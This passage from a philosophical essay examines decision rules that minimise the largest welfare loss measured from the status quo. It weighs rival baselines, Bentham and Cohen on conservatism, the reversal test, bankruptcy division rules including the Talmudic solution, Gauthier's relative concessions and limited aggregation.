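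With only one patient, the baseline doesn't affect the decision, because treatment is 25 points better whatever we measure from. It matters once the decision affects someone else. Suppose that paying for her treatment means closing a service used by a man at 50, who would then fall to 30. Measured from the present state, the largest loss is his 20 points if she is treated and her 40 if she isn't, so the loss rule favors treatment. Measured from the outcome of doing nothing, the largest loss is 20 with treatment and zero without it, so the same rule favors leaving her to fall to 20. Nobody loses anything from inaction when inaction is the baseline, so a rule with that baseline can never require an act that leaves someone worse off than inaction would. Measuring from the present state gives inaction no such advantage when things would get worse without action.

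### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise

Philosophers who study harm have long debated two of these baselines. On the temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual account, it harms her if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. The patient's case seems to refute the temporal account, since a doctor who halts her decline at 45 has hardly harmed her. Unruh (2022) writes in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that philosophers seldom take the temporal account seriously because its counterexamples seem fatal, but she thinks it can survive them and is more plausible than the counterfactual account.

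One way to defend it is to ask what caused the decline. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of the view that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off, and uses a historical baseline. On such a view the doctor has not harmed the patient, because the disease, not the treatment, took her from 60 to 45. The loss rule counts the whole 15 points against treatment, whatever caused them. But the rule isn't a test of whether the doctor has harmed anyone, and it still recommends treatment because the patient would lose 40 points without it.

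The counterfactual account has trouble with gifts. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses the objection that the account obscures the difference between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. The present-state baseline preserves this difference, because Robin has lost nothing he had.

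Measuring losses from the present state also misses some real injuries. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, the utilitarian jurist Jeremy Bentham imagines that someone's slander stops a friend from giving him a benefit he had not expected. He is as well off as he was the day before, so his loss from the present state is zero, and he doesn't feel disappointed. But he thinks it obvious that the slanderer has injured him.

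Unruh concludes that the temporal account can't identify every harm, and combines it with the view that being badly off is itself a harm. If she is right, someone who wants to limit the worst harm has to consider people's welfare levels as well as their losses, but the plain loss rule is based only on losses.

### Security and expectation

Bentham also gave the classic argument for protecting what people already have. He wrote that people feel pleasure and pain about the future as well as the present. Expectation connects the moments of a person's life and lets them plan, and the law makes expectation possible by securing their possessions. Upsetting an expectation therefore causes a separate harm, which he called the "pain of disappointed expectation".

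Bentham's analysis of attacks on property separates the pain of loss from the mere lack of the thing taken. A man who never owned a farm lacks one, which Bentham calls only a negative evil. A man whose farm is seized also lacks one, but he suffers from losing something he had built his and his family's plans around. His neighbors then begin to fear for their own farms. If seizures continue, they stop working for a future they don't expect to enjoy. Bentham thought the lack and the pain of loss were confined to the victim, while the fear and the idleness could spread through a whole country.

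This is a strong argument against confiscation, but it protects what people expect to have, which can differ from what they have now. A tenant whose lease ends in June doesn't expect to be living in the flat in July. A clerk may have counted on a pension for twenty years, and cancelling it would upset his plans even though he hasn't received any of it yet. *Property's Morale*, a law review article, opens with Bentham's remark that property is "nothing but a basis of expectation". On that view, present holdings matter only because people usually expect to keep them. Bentham recommended reducing inequality through the law of inheritance, since the owner's hopes and fears end at death.

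In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick identified a deeper difficulty. He observed that people commonly regard the customary distribution of rights and burdens as natural and think they should be able to rely on it, but they also judge it against an ideal distribution that may never have existed. He considered reconciling these two ideas the chief problem of political justice. The loss rule adopts the first and leaves out the second, so it would count a slaveholder's loss of settled expectations like anyone else's.

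### The worth of what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends the present state without appealing to expectations. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he describes a bias in favor of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it, or may value it because of its special relation to them. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. Ralf Bader, reviewing the essay for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, notes that a sufficiently better replacement can outweigh the bias.

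Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and afterwards gives Job ten new children and twice as many animals as he had before. Nebel thinks Job had reason to want his first family preserved and to regret its replacement, since having new children doesn't cancel the loss of the first ones.

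The example makes it hard to use Cohen to support the loss rule, which compares a person's total welfare before and after. If Job's new life goes as well for him as the old one did, the rule counts no loss to him, although ten of his children are dead. (It would count their deaths as losses to them.) Cohen objected to treating valuable things as interchangeable containers of value, and a welfare score treats them this way. His principle would support a rule about preserving families, paintings and universities, but it gives no reason to keep a person's welfare at 90.

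Cohen, who was a socialist, did not intend his conservatism to protect unjust advantages either, since injustice has no value to conserve. Nebel agrees, but points out that good and bad things often come together, as the pyramids and slavery did in ancient Egypt, and that ending an injustice may leave people with something to regret. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, found no strong general objection in Cohen's view to using technology to improve human capacities, and thought that the view might even favor it.

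Other philosophers doubt that Cohen's cases require a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a consequentialist can explain many of them by counting features such as historical significance as part of a thing's value. An old cathedral may then be worth more than a prettier new one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that our attachments to things give us reason to preserve them. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and it hurts to break the attachment.

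### Does losing hurt more?

Welfare already includes any extra pain of losing something rather than never having had it, so that pain is not a separate reason to measure from the present state. Suppose that moving house would lower a woman's welfare from 60 to 50 if she felt no grief, and that grief would lower it by another 5. Her welfare after the move is 45 and her loss is 15. Giving those 15 points extra weight because losses hurt would count the grief twice.

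The same reply applies to most of Bentham's argument. The neighbors' fear lowers their welfare, and so does the poverty that follows when they stop working. A decision-maker who forecasts welfare properly will count both harms under the option that causes them, and can then apply any decision rule. As a utilitarian, Bentham could protect security without giving losses any weight beyond the suffering they cause.

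How much people dislike losses is an empirical question, but a decision-maker can't simply rely on their predictions. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. The woman may predict 10 points of grief and suffer 5. If the decision-maker's welfare measure leaves out grief, it is sensible to add something for losses. That corrects the measure of welfare, but it doesn't show that the present state has special moral status.

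### Starting from here

The economist James Buchanan based his defense of the status quo on consent. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) he denied that any outside observer has the authority to say which distribution is best. In his view, only agreement among the people concerned can justify a change, and they must start from the present distribution because it is the one that exists. He didn't claim that it is just. He also thought that privileged people might agree to give something up if they expected the present settlement to collapse otherwise.

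However, requiring consent doesn't lead to the loss rule. If a change needs everyone's agreement, anyone who would lose 2 points can refuse it, but the loss rule imposes that loss whenever every other option would make somebody lose more. The loss rule also uses the wrong baseline for Buchanan's purpose when the status quo is ending. If the patient refuses treatment, she falls from 60 to 20, so she decides what to accept by comparing it with 20. An argument from consent supports a baseline of doing nothing, or more exactly of what happens when people fail to agree.

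### The owner and the nine workers

Suppose an owner has a welfare of 90 and each of nine workers has 10. A reform would put the owner at 50 and each worker at 20. Total welfare would rise from 180 to 230, and the welfare of the worst off would double. But the owner would lose 40, and nobody loses anything if things stay as they are. The loss rule therefore rules out the reform, and would do so even if there were nine thousand workers.

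The regret rule also blocks the reform, so the baseline is only part of the reason. With the reform, the owner would end up 40 points below his best available result, while without it each worker would end up only 10 points below his own. Voorhoeve's square-root curve gives the same verdict, with a complaint of 2.4 for the owner and 1.3 for each worker, though a steeper curve could reverse it. All these methods compare one person's stake with another's, and the owner has more at stake than any single worker.

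The present-state baseline is especially problematic because it ignores how the owner came to have 90 points. Suppose all ten people had 18 points last year, and he then stole 8 from each of the others. The loss rule would have forbidden the theft beforehand, because nine people would each lose 8 points, while nobody would lose anything if things were left alone. Once the theft is complete, the same rule forbids returning the points, because the thief would lose 72.

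Buchanan might look for a bargain. If people could transfer welfare point for point, the workers could give the owner 40 points in compensation for the reform. He would remain at 90 and they would each have about 15.6, so all ten could agree. But if the owner's position rests on theft, this arrangement makes the victims compensate the thief for no longer profiting from it.

Rawls raised this kind of objection against the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's theory of bargaining. Braithwaite imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who can hear each other from their rooms. Luke would rather have silence than have both play at once, while Matthew would rather both play. This puts Matthew in the stronger position if they fail to agree, so Braithwaite's solution gives him more evenings to play. Rawls called this position a "threat advantage" and denied that dividing things according to it was a conception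 of justice. He thought Braithwaite's theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

The loss rule doesn't reward threats directly, so Matthew gets nothing extra for being able to put up with noise. But if he has already used that advantage to take most of the evenings, the rule counts giving any of them back as a loss. Rawls avoided this by starting his parties from an equal division, where nobody has yet gained anything by pressure.

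### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to detect an unjustified preference for the status quo. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall, the test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. Anyone who says yes to both is claiming that the quantity is now at a local optimum, a point from which small moves either way make things worse. Few points are like that, so the person needs to explain why the present one is. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people who think that raising it would have bad consequences also think that lowering it would.

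They also describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep their current combination of price and reliability, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep theirs, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. Such a close match between the two groups' tastes and the service they already had is unlikely to be an accident.

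The loss rule produces the same pattern, always ranking the current division of a fixed total above every other division. If two people stand at 90 and 10, it rejects both (80, 20) and (100, 0), because somebody loses 10 points in each. If they stand at 80 and 20, it rejects both (90, 10) and (70, 30) for the same reason.

A defender can reply that the loss rule limits what a decision-maker may do to people and doesn't rank divisions by their consequences. Taking 10 points from either person may then be wrong even if 90 and 10 is a bad division. Bostrom and Ord leave room for this reply, because they apply their test only to judgments about consequences and leave open whether there are other moral constraints. But the defender still has to explain why there is a constraint against taking the 10 points, and the fact that somebody already has them isn't a sufficient explanation.

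Bostrom and Ord accept several reasons why changing something in either direction might be bad. Making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles and would bring no obvious benefit, so one can sensibly oppose both an increase and a decrease in height. Such costs can justify leaving a distribution alone, but people pay them once, while the benefits of a reform may last for generations. Risk can also be a reason to keep the status quo if the possible losses from a change are larger or more likely than the possible gains. The workers' case for reform still holds unless someone shows that these costs and risks would cancel out the gain.

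Nebel thinks that Cohen's conservatism can pass the test. If raising and lowering intelligence would both damage valuable existing ways of life, a person has some reason to oppose both. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for a change may be stronger. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) replies that inclinations we can't justify in words probably still have some enduring adaptive value. That may be true of a fear of heights, but it is a weak defense of a particular division of welfare, since nothing has selected the owner's 90 for its good effects on the workers.

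Nebel also argues that the status quo can serve as a fixed point for comparing options. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, in which case every available option might be worse than some other. A decision-maker could still rank the options by how much better or worse each is than the status quo. The same stability lets the loss rule avoid the cycles of the Complaint Model, but any fixed baseline would provide it, including an equal division or last year's distribution. Nebel chooses the status quo because deliberation begins there, and he offers the proposal only as worth considering.

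In Bostrom and Ord's second test, the "double reversal test", a chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and people use a permanent gene therapy to keep their intelligence at its present level. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise if nobody intervenes. Few people would want to poison the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord infer that the higher level is good, and would also have been good if people had used the therapy when there was no chemical in the water. The test uses an ambiguity in the term "status quo", since preserving it first means keeping intelligence at its present level and later means not interfering.

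The loss rule can give opposite advice about the owner and the workers, depending on whether losses are measured from the present state or from what would happen if nobody acted. Suppose a river is changing course and, if nobody intervenes, will take the owner from 90 to 50 and each worker from 10 to 20. Measured from the present state, the owner is about to lose 40, so the rule recommends a dam. Measured from the baseline of doing nothing, a dam would leave each worker 10 worse off, so the rule forbids it. If instead the river stays where it is and the workers propose to dig a new channel with the same effects, the rule forbids the digging on both baselines. The baseline of doing nothing therefore allows the outcome when the river causes it but not when the workers do, a difference that someone who cares only about consequences can't defend. The present-state baseline is more consistent,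 but only because it rules out the workers' gain in both cases.

### Do intuitions about losses depend on wording?

The case for the loss rule relies on a widespread feeling that taking something from a person is worse than failing to give it to her. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily wording can affect such judgments. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and asked them to choose between two programs. When they described one program as saving 200 people and the other as offering a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% preferred the certain program. When they described the same programs as letting 400 die or offering a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22% preferred the certain one.

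Tamara Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, used this research to question the moral distinction between killing and letting die. In a pair of cases that Philippa Foot devised and Warren Quinn later discussed, you can save five people from death. In one case you must leave another person to drown to reach them, and in the other you must drive over someone trapped on the road. Most people think it is permissible to leave the one to drown but wrong to drive over the other. Horowitz suggested that they take what would happen without their intervention as the reference point. The drowning person would die anyway, so not rescuing him withholds a gain. The trapped person would live, so driving over him imposes a loss, and people give more weight to losses. If this is the whole explanation, the intuition reflects a habit of evaluating outcomes and is no evidence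 for the moral distinction.

Kamm replied, as *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses* recounts, that the distinction between doing and allowing can be separated from the distinction between gains and losses. The drowning person is alive now, so measured from the present state, he would lose as much by dying as the trapped person would. Both deaths are then losses, yet driving over someone still seems worse than leaving someone to drown. *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses* proposes a different link between the distinctions, in which a shift in the baseline changes whether people see an act as doing harm or allowing it, and so changes the risks they will take. People gamble to avoid causing extra deaths but play safe when they are preventing deaths.

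The loss rule isn't vulnerable to Tversky and Kahneman's wording effect, because it fixes a baseline in advance. All 600 people are alive on the day of the decision under either description. But the dispute leaves the rule with little support from intuition. If Horowitz is right, the feeling that losses matter more may be only a product of how people frame a choice. If Kamm is right, part of that feeling is about what an agent does to someone, which the rule ignores by counting the same loss whether a doctor kills a patient or lets her die. A defender needs cases in which nobody does anything harmful and everyone ends up at the same level, but one person's fall to that level still seems to matter more than another's failure to rise above it.

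### Who happens to stand where

Suppose two people stand at 90 and 30 when the status quo ends, and the only options are (70, 25) and (35, 80).

| | First person | Second person | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 90 | 30 | |
| Option A | 70 | 25 | 20 |
| Option B | 35 | 80 | 55 |

The loss rule selects A. Yet B is better at every position, since the worse-off person has 35 instead of 25 and the better-off person has 80 instead of 70. The rule therefore violates Anonymous Pareto. If the two people had started in each other's places, at 30 and 90, the largest losses would be 65 under A and 10 under B, and the rule would select B. Its ranking of the same two results depends on which person was previously better off.

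The rule is still impartial in one sense. It applies the same formula to everybody, and if we swap the two people's names throughout, including in the status quo, it picks the same option with the names swapped. But it is not impartial between people with different histories. Someone who thought she was equally likely to be either person would choose B, whether she cared about the average or only about the worst case.

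Anyone who believes in property rights has to accept some departures from this stricter impartiality. If one man has two healthy kidneys and another has none, we don't redistribute kidneys just because the resulting set of positions would be better. But the first man's claim to his kidneys doesn't rest only on his having them now, because they are parts of his body. The person at 90 would need a reason of that sort to justify keeping the second person at 25, and under the loss rule her only reason is that she was at 90.

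### Measuring from what people are entitled to

An obvious remedy is to replace the status quo with entitlements. If eᵢ is the welfare to which person i is entitled, the rule becomes

minimise maxᵢ (eᵢ − wᵢ(a))

and the owner no longer presents a problem if he came by his 90 through theft. If each of the ten people is entitled to the 18 they had before, the workers are now 8 points short. Under the reform nobody falls short, so the new rule selects it. The slandered man in Bentham's example could also have a complaint, if he was entitled to be free of malicious interference with his friends' gifts.

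However, the formula can now protect the owner or dispossess him, depending almost entirely on which theory of justice we use to set the entitlements. Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary transfers, however unequal the outcome. If the owner earned his 90 in this way, eᵢ is 90 for him and 10 for each worker, and the rule blocks the reform again. For Rawls, people are entitled to what they can legitimately expect under just institutions, so we must know which institutions are just before we can fill in the numbers. If everyone is entitled to the same level of welfare, the formula becomes the level rule, for the same reason the loss rule does when everyone starts equal.

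Entitlements are also difficult to measure in units of welfare. People are usually entitled to particular things, such as a wage, a house or a course of treatment, and seldom to an amount of welfare. Two people with equal rights to the same treatment may benefit from it by very different amounts. A decision-maker would have to convert each right into welfare before she could say who falls furthest short of what they are entitled to.

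Once the entitlements are settled, the maximin rule can still help when the decision-maker can't honor every claim. If a company can't pay all its creditors, the debts establish what each is owed, and the remaining question is how to share the shortfall. One possible answer is to minimise the largest shortfall any creditor bears. Most of the moral justification then comes from the theory of entitlement rather than from the maximin rule.

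Someone who accepts an entitlement baseline may still have practical reasons to start from the present state. It is much easier to observe than what people deserve or would have had, and it may be a reasonable estimate of their entitlements where they acquired their holdings fairly. But the match between holdings and entitlements is then only presumed, and the workers can rebut it by showing that the owner acquired the 90 unfairly.

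## What does the rule choose when every option makes someone worse off?

The loss rule is easy to apply while the status quo can continue. Nobody loses anything if things stay as they are, so the largest loss is zero, and the rule ranks this option above any change that takes even one point from one person. Each person therefore has a veto over every change that would hurt her, even if she came by her position unjustly, and nobody needs to measure how much she would lose.

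In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and his fellow economist Gordon Tullock explain why people might want such a veto. They imagine a driller with more modern equipment than most other drillers. The others' drilling imposes costs on him, so he may welcome collective limits. But if a simple majority sets the quotas, it may set them at his expense. Only a rule that requires everyone's consent frees him from that worry.

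In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) objected that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. One difficulty is that a veto protects people only if things can stay as they are. When a reservoir is drying up, or a car is skidding toward two pedestrians, somebody will lose no matter who refuses consent. A decision-maker who follows the loss rule must then compare losses.

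Even when every option makes someone worse off, some people in effect keep their veto. In the earlier example of an owner at 90 and nine workers at 10, a reform would lower the owner's welfare by 40 points. Suppose the old arrangement is now collapsing, and each worker will fall to 0 without the reform. The largest loss is 10 without the reform and 40 with it, so the loss rule still rejects the reform. If 0 is the lowest possible welfare, no worker can lose more than 10 points, so the owner always has more to lose.

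### People who lose either way

The rule can also let one person's losses determine the choice because she will lose heavily under every option. Suppose Dee loses 50 points and Ed loses nothing under option X, while Dee loses 49 and Ed loses 48 under option Y. The rule chooses Y because its largest loss is one point smaller, even though Ed loses 48 points more than he would under X.

| | Dee's loss | Ed's loss | Largest loss | Dee's regret | Ed's regret | Largest regret |
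|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 49 | 48 | 49 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The loss rule selects Y, so Ed gives up 48 points to save Dee 1. The regret rule selects X, because X leaves Dee only 1 point short of her best available result, while Y leaves Ed 48 short of his.

The rules disagree because of Dee's unavoidable loss, the 49 points she loses under both options. Those points give her no reason to prefer either option, but they make her loss the largest under both. If one person's unavoidable loss is greater than anything anyone else could lose, the loss rule selects the option she prefers, no matter how many people are in Ed's position. Other people's losses matter only if she is indifferent and the decision-maker breaks the tie by leximin.

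The level rule can give the worst-off person the same kind of control, but her being badly off provides at least some justification. Dee may not be badly off. If she and Ed both start at 100, X leaves them at 50 and 100, while Y leaves them at 51 and 52. The level rule then selects Y too, and people who give absolute priority to the worst-off will accept that. If Dee starts at 200 and Ed at 60, the same losses leave them at 150 and 60 under X, and at 151 and 12 under Y. The loss rule still selects Y, although Dee is far better off than Ed under either option.

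An obvious compromise is to give unavoidable losses some weight, but less than full weight. If uᵢ is a person's unavoidable loss and rᵢ(a) is her regret under option a, the rule becomes

minimise maxᵢ (θuᵢ + rᵢ(a))

where θ is between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 1 gives the loss rule, and setting it to 0 gives the regret rule. This version selects X whenever θ is below 47/49, or about 0.96, so a small discount is enough to spare Ed.

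However, the same discount recreates the problem on the island with 900 patients. There, the regret rule selected the road Omega, which made every place in the queue worse, while the loss rule selected Alpha. The compromise selects Alpha only if θ is above 896/897, or about 0.999. No value of θ gives both X and Alpha, so someone who wants both has to give up this way of combining the two rules.

### Sharing what is left

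The decision-maker can often divide the loss. Suppose three people have 100, 200 and 300 units of water, and then the total falls to 200. These amounts measure welfare only if every unit does everyone the same amount of good.

Economists call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, since a failed company's creditors are in much the same position. Its formal study goes back to the work of O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*. In the standard model, nobody pays in, nobody receives more than her claim, and the awards use up everything there is. Here each person's claim is what she held before the shortage. (A debt is something a creditor is owed, whereas a holding may be stolen, but the arithmetic is the same.)

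*The Three Musketeers. Old Solutions to Bankruptcy Problems* (Herrero 2000) compares three classic rules. Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, up to her claim. Equal losses takes the same amount from everyone, but nobody loses more than her claim. The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of her claim.

| | Held 100 | Held 200 | Held 300 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
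| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 233.3 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 200 |
| Regret rule | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If we treat units of water as welfare, the level rule selects equal awards and the loss rule selects equal losses. We can find the loss rule's division by taking water from all three people at the same rate. When each has lost 100 units, the first person has none left and 100 units of the shortage remain, so the other two lose 50 more each. Any other division would make somebody lose more than 150.

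The regret rule gives the third person less because she could not have received more than 200 units under any division. She would have lost the other 100 units she held whatever the division. The loss rule counts that unavoidable loss in her favor, while the regret rule excludes it, just as it excluded Dee's 49 points.

The proportional rule is also a version of the loss rule if welfare rises with the logarithm of a person's water. Halving someone's supply then lowers her welfare by the same amount whether she had 100 units or 300, so minimizing the largest welfare loss means taking the same fraction from everybody. Taking all of the first person's water would cause her an infinite loss of welfare. Whether the loss rule leaves her with nothing therefore depends on how we convert water into welfare.

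Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, defines two rules as dual if one divides what is available in the same way as the other divides what is missing. Equal awards and equal losses are dual, because equal awards divides the 200 units that remain in the same way as equal losses divides the 400 that are gone. The proportional rule is its own dual, so it gives the same result whether it divides what remains or what is gone.

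People are likely to describe the problem in whichever way suits them. Nalebuff (2019) makes this point about negotiations, where each side can look at its gains or at what it gives up from its ideal outcome, and picks the view that favors it if the two lead to different results. The person who held 100 units will talk about sharing the remaining water, while the person who held 300 will talk about sharing the shortage.

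Aumann and Maschler (1985) explain in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* that the medieval jurist Maimonides used both rules. He divided a bankrupt estate by equal awards. But if all the bidders at an auction backed out and the seller could not find another buyer, he divided the seller's loss equally among them, with nobody paying more than his own bid. Aumann and Maschler suggest that which way money flows may matter less than how people see the transaction. Creditors who receive a payment are still worse off than before they made the loan, and may see the whole transaction as a loss. People who are about to give up water they already use are even more likely to see it that way.

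The Talmud divides an estate of 200 differently, giving 50, 75 and 75 to creditors who claim 100, 200 and 300. Aumann and Maschler derived these figures from another Talmudic case, in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, and they divide the other half equally, so the first gets three quarters. Any two of the creditors divide their joint award in the same way. For example, the first two receive 125 between them, but the first creditor claims only 100. She concedes 25 to the second, and they split the remaining 100 equally, which leaves them with 50 and 75.

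A maximin rule that considers complaints from groups as well as individuals gives the same figures. Suppose a group can always secure whatever would be left after everyone outside it had been paid in full. The second and third creditors can then secure 100, since paying the first in full uses up 100 of the 200. A group's margin is the amount it receives beyond what it could have secured. The Talmudic division makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Game theorists call this solution the nucleolus. The first creditor, who can secure nothing alone, receives 50, so her margin is 50, and the other two together also have a margin of 50.

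Aumann and Maschler also offer a psychological reason for the division. Someone who recovers more than half her claim thinks about what she has lost, while someone who recovers less writes off the debt and thinks about what she has received. They consider it unjust for some creditors to recover more than half their claims while others recover less. If 400 units of water remained, for example, equal losses would take 66.7 from each person, which is two thirds of the first person's holding but less than a quarter of the third's. The Talmudic rule would take 50, 75 and 75, so nobody would lose more than half.

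The axioms in this literature help show what someone must accept to defend equal losses. One of them, conditional null compensation, requires that a person receive nothing if her claim is small enough relative to the amount left. Here the second and third people held 100 and 200 more than the first. Those differences total 300, more than the 200 units left, so the first person gets no water. Thomson reports a theorem by Carmen Herrero and Antonio Villar about equal awards. Its mirror image is that equal losses is the only rule that satisfies both this axiom and composition up, which requires that dividing an estate in instalments give the same result as dividing it all at once.

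The rule also fails what Thomson calls the reasonable lower bound. With three people, this bound guarantees each person a third of her claim or a third of what is left, whichever is smaller. Here that is 33.3 units for the first person and 66.7 for each of the others, so equal losses gives the first two people too little. The proportional rule meets the bound here but can fail it in other cases.

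Another result gives some support to equal losses. José-Manuel Giménez-Gómez and María-Carmen Marco, whose work Thomson describes, require that a person with a larger claim neither receive less nor lose less than someone with a smaller one. They give each person the least she could receive under any division that meets this requirement, subtract that amount from her claim, and repeat the process with what remains. In the water example, the first step awards 0, 33.3 and 66.7, and the totals converge to 0, 50 and 150 over later steps. Although the method resembles a guarantee for everyone, it guarantees the smallest holder nothing at any step.

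Villar and Herrero (2000), in *The Three Musketeers*, aim to clarify which situations suit each of the four rules. The reasonable lower bound seems most important if the first person needs some of the water to live. It would be less important if all three were investors and the 100 units were a small part of what the first person owned.

### Gauthier's relative concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a related principle in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as part of an attempt to derive morality from rational bargaining. He called it minimax relative concession. Each person begins by claiming the best result that she could get from cooperation. The bargainers then choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. If bᵢ is her best available result and dᵢ is her welfare in the "initial bargaining position", before any cooperation, her relative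 concession is

(bᵢ − wᵢ(a)) / (bᵢ − dᵢ)

The numerator is her regret, and the denominator is everything she stood to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the initial bargaining position to the state of nature in older social contract theories and to Rawls's original position.

Suppose the three water users will get nothing unless they agree, and nobody may receive more than she held before. The most they could receive is 100, 200 and 200 respectively. Under the principle, each concedes 60% of that maximum, which leaves 40, 80 and 80. These shares are proportional to the most each person could still have received, while the proportional rule bases shares on what each person held before.

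Gauthier's principle has the advantage of requiring less comparability between people than the loss or regret rule. Changing the zero point or the unit of one person's welfare scale doesn't change her relative concession. But the principle therefore disregards how much people have at stake. If the initial position gives Dee and Ed each the worse of their two results, then Dee concedes everything under X and Ed concedes everything under Y. The principle treats her 1 point and his 48 as equal concessions. If the two can agree to draw lots, it recommends an even chance of each option.

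Gauthier didn't let people bargain from whatever they currently had. His "Lockean proviso", named after the philosopher John Locke, forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". Someone who has gained by theft must therefore give up the proceeds before the bargaining starts. Fishkin (1988) argued in *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification* that, even with this proviso, the principle does not define "essential justice", contrary to Gauthier's claim.

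### One large loss or many slightly smaller ones

Harsanyi's complaint about maximin also applies to the loss rule, which will make a thousand people lose 9 points each to spare one other person a loss of 10. Changing the baseline doesn't solve this. The regret rule makes the same choice if everyone who loses under one option would lose nothing under the other.

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve, whose island case counted against the Complaint Model, defends a way to take into account how many people are affected. Many people think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many also think we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, allows smaller claims to add up only if they are strong enough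 compared with the largest competing claim.

The philosopher Patrick Tomlin sets out the steps in *On Limited Aggregation*. A person has a claim to help if her welfare is at stake. Her claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

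If we ignore differences in welfare levels, a claim of 9 is surely relevant to a claim of 10. The thousand people's claims then add up to 9,000, so the one person takes the loss of 10. If each of the thousand had only 0.1 at stake, their claims would total 100, but each would be too small to count, so the decision-maker would spare the one person.

The principle also prevents Dee from controlling the choice. She would gain 1 point from Y and Ed would gain 48 from X, so the principle selects X. Adding up losses from the status quo would give the same result, because the total loss is 50 points under X, all of it Dee's, and 97 under Y. But a decision-maker who adds losses is no longer following a maximin rule.

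She also needs a threshold for relevance. Suppose a loss counts only if it is at least half as large as the largest loss on the other side. A thousand losses of 5 then count as 5,000 against a loss of 10, while a thousand losses of 4.9 are ignored.

The threshold causes further trouble when people on the same side lose different amounts, because one more loss can reverse the choice. Suppose that under the first option one person loses 10 points and a thousand others lose 4 each, while under the second a hundred people lose 6 each. All these losses are relevant, so the totals are 4,010 and 600, and the rule chooses the second option. Now suppose that one more person would lose 9 points under the second option. A loss of 4 is less than half of 9, so the thousand losses stop counting. The totals become 10 and 609, and the rule chooses the first option, even though its losses still add up to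 4,010.

Tomlin argued that views of this kind violate plausible requirements of consistency. Mann defends them against his objections in *The relevance view*. Whatever the outcome of that debate, any view that lets nearly equal losses add up will favor the thousand people who would each lose 9, while the loss rule will always favor the one who would lose 10.

### Drawing lots

If a loss can't be divided, people can still share the risk of bearing it. As with maximin on levels, the choice depends on whether the rule is applied to expected or actual results. If one of two people must lose 10 points, the rule ranks tossing a coin above choosing a victim outright when applied to expected losses, but ranks the two options equally when applied to actual losses.

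The difference grows with the size of the group. In a lottery where exactly one of a million people will lose 50 points, each person's expected loss is 0.00005. If everyone would lose 0.001 under the alternative, the expected-loss version selects the lottery, although we know that somebody will lose 50. The actual-loss version selects the alternative. But if that version counts every possible loss, it will also make people accept losses to avoid a danger that almost certainly won't affect anyone, as in Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago.

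A decision-maker can avoid both results by finding the largest loss in each possible outcome and then taking the average, weighted by probability:

minimise E[maxᵢ (sᵢ − wᵢ)]

In the lottery with one certain victim, the largest loss is always 50, so the average largest loss is 50. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will lose 50, the average is 0.00005. This version of the rule therefore gives more protection when there is sure to be a victim, even if nobody knows who it will be. It ranks tossing a coin to choose between two people no higher than choosing one of them directly, because the largest loss is 10 whoever loses. People who think the coin is fairer have to add fairness as a separate consideration, or count the chance of escaping the loss as a benefit.

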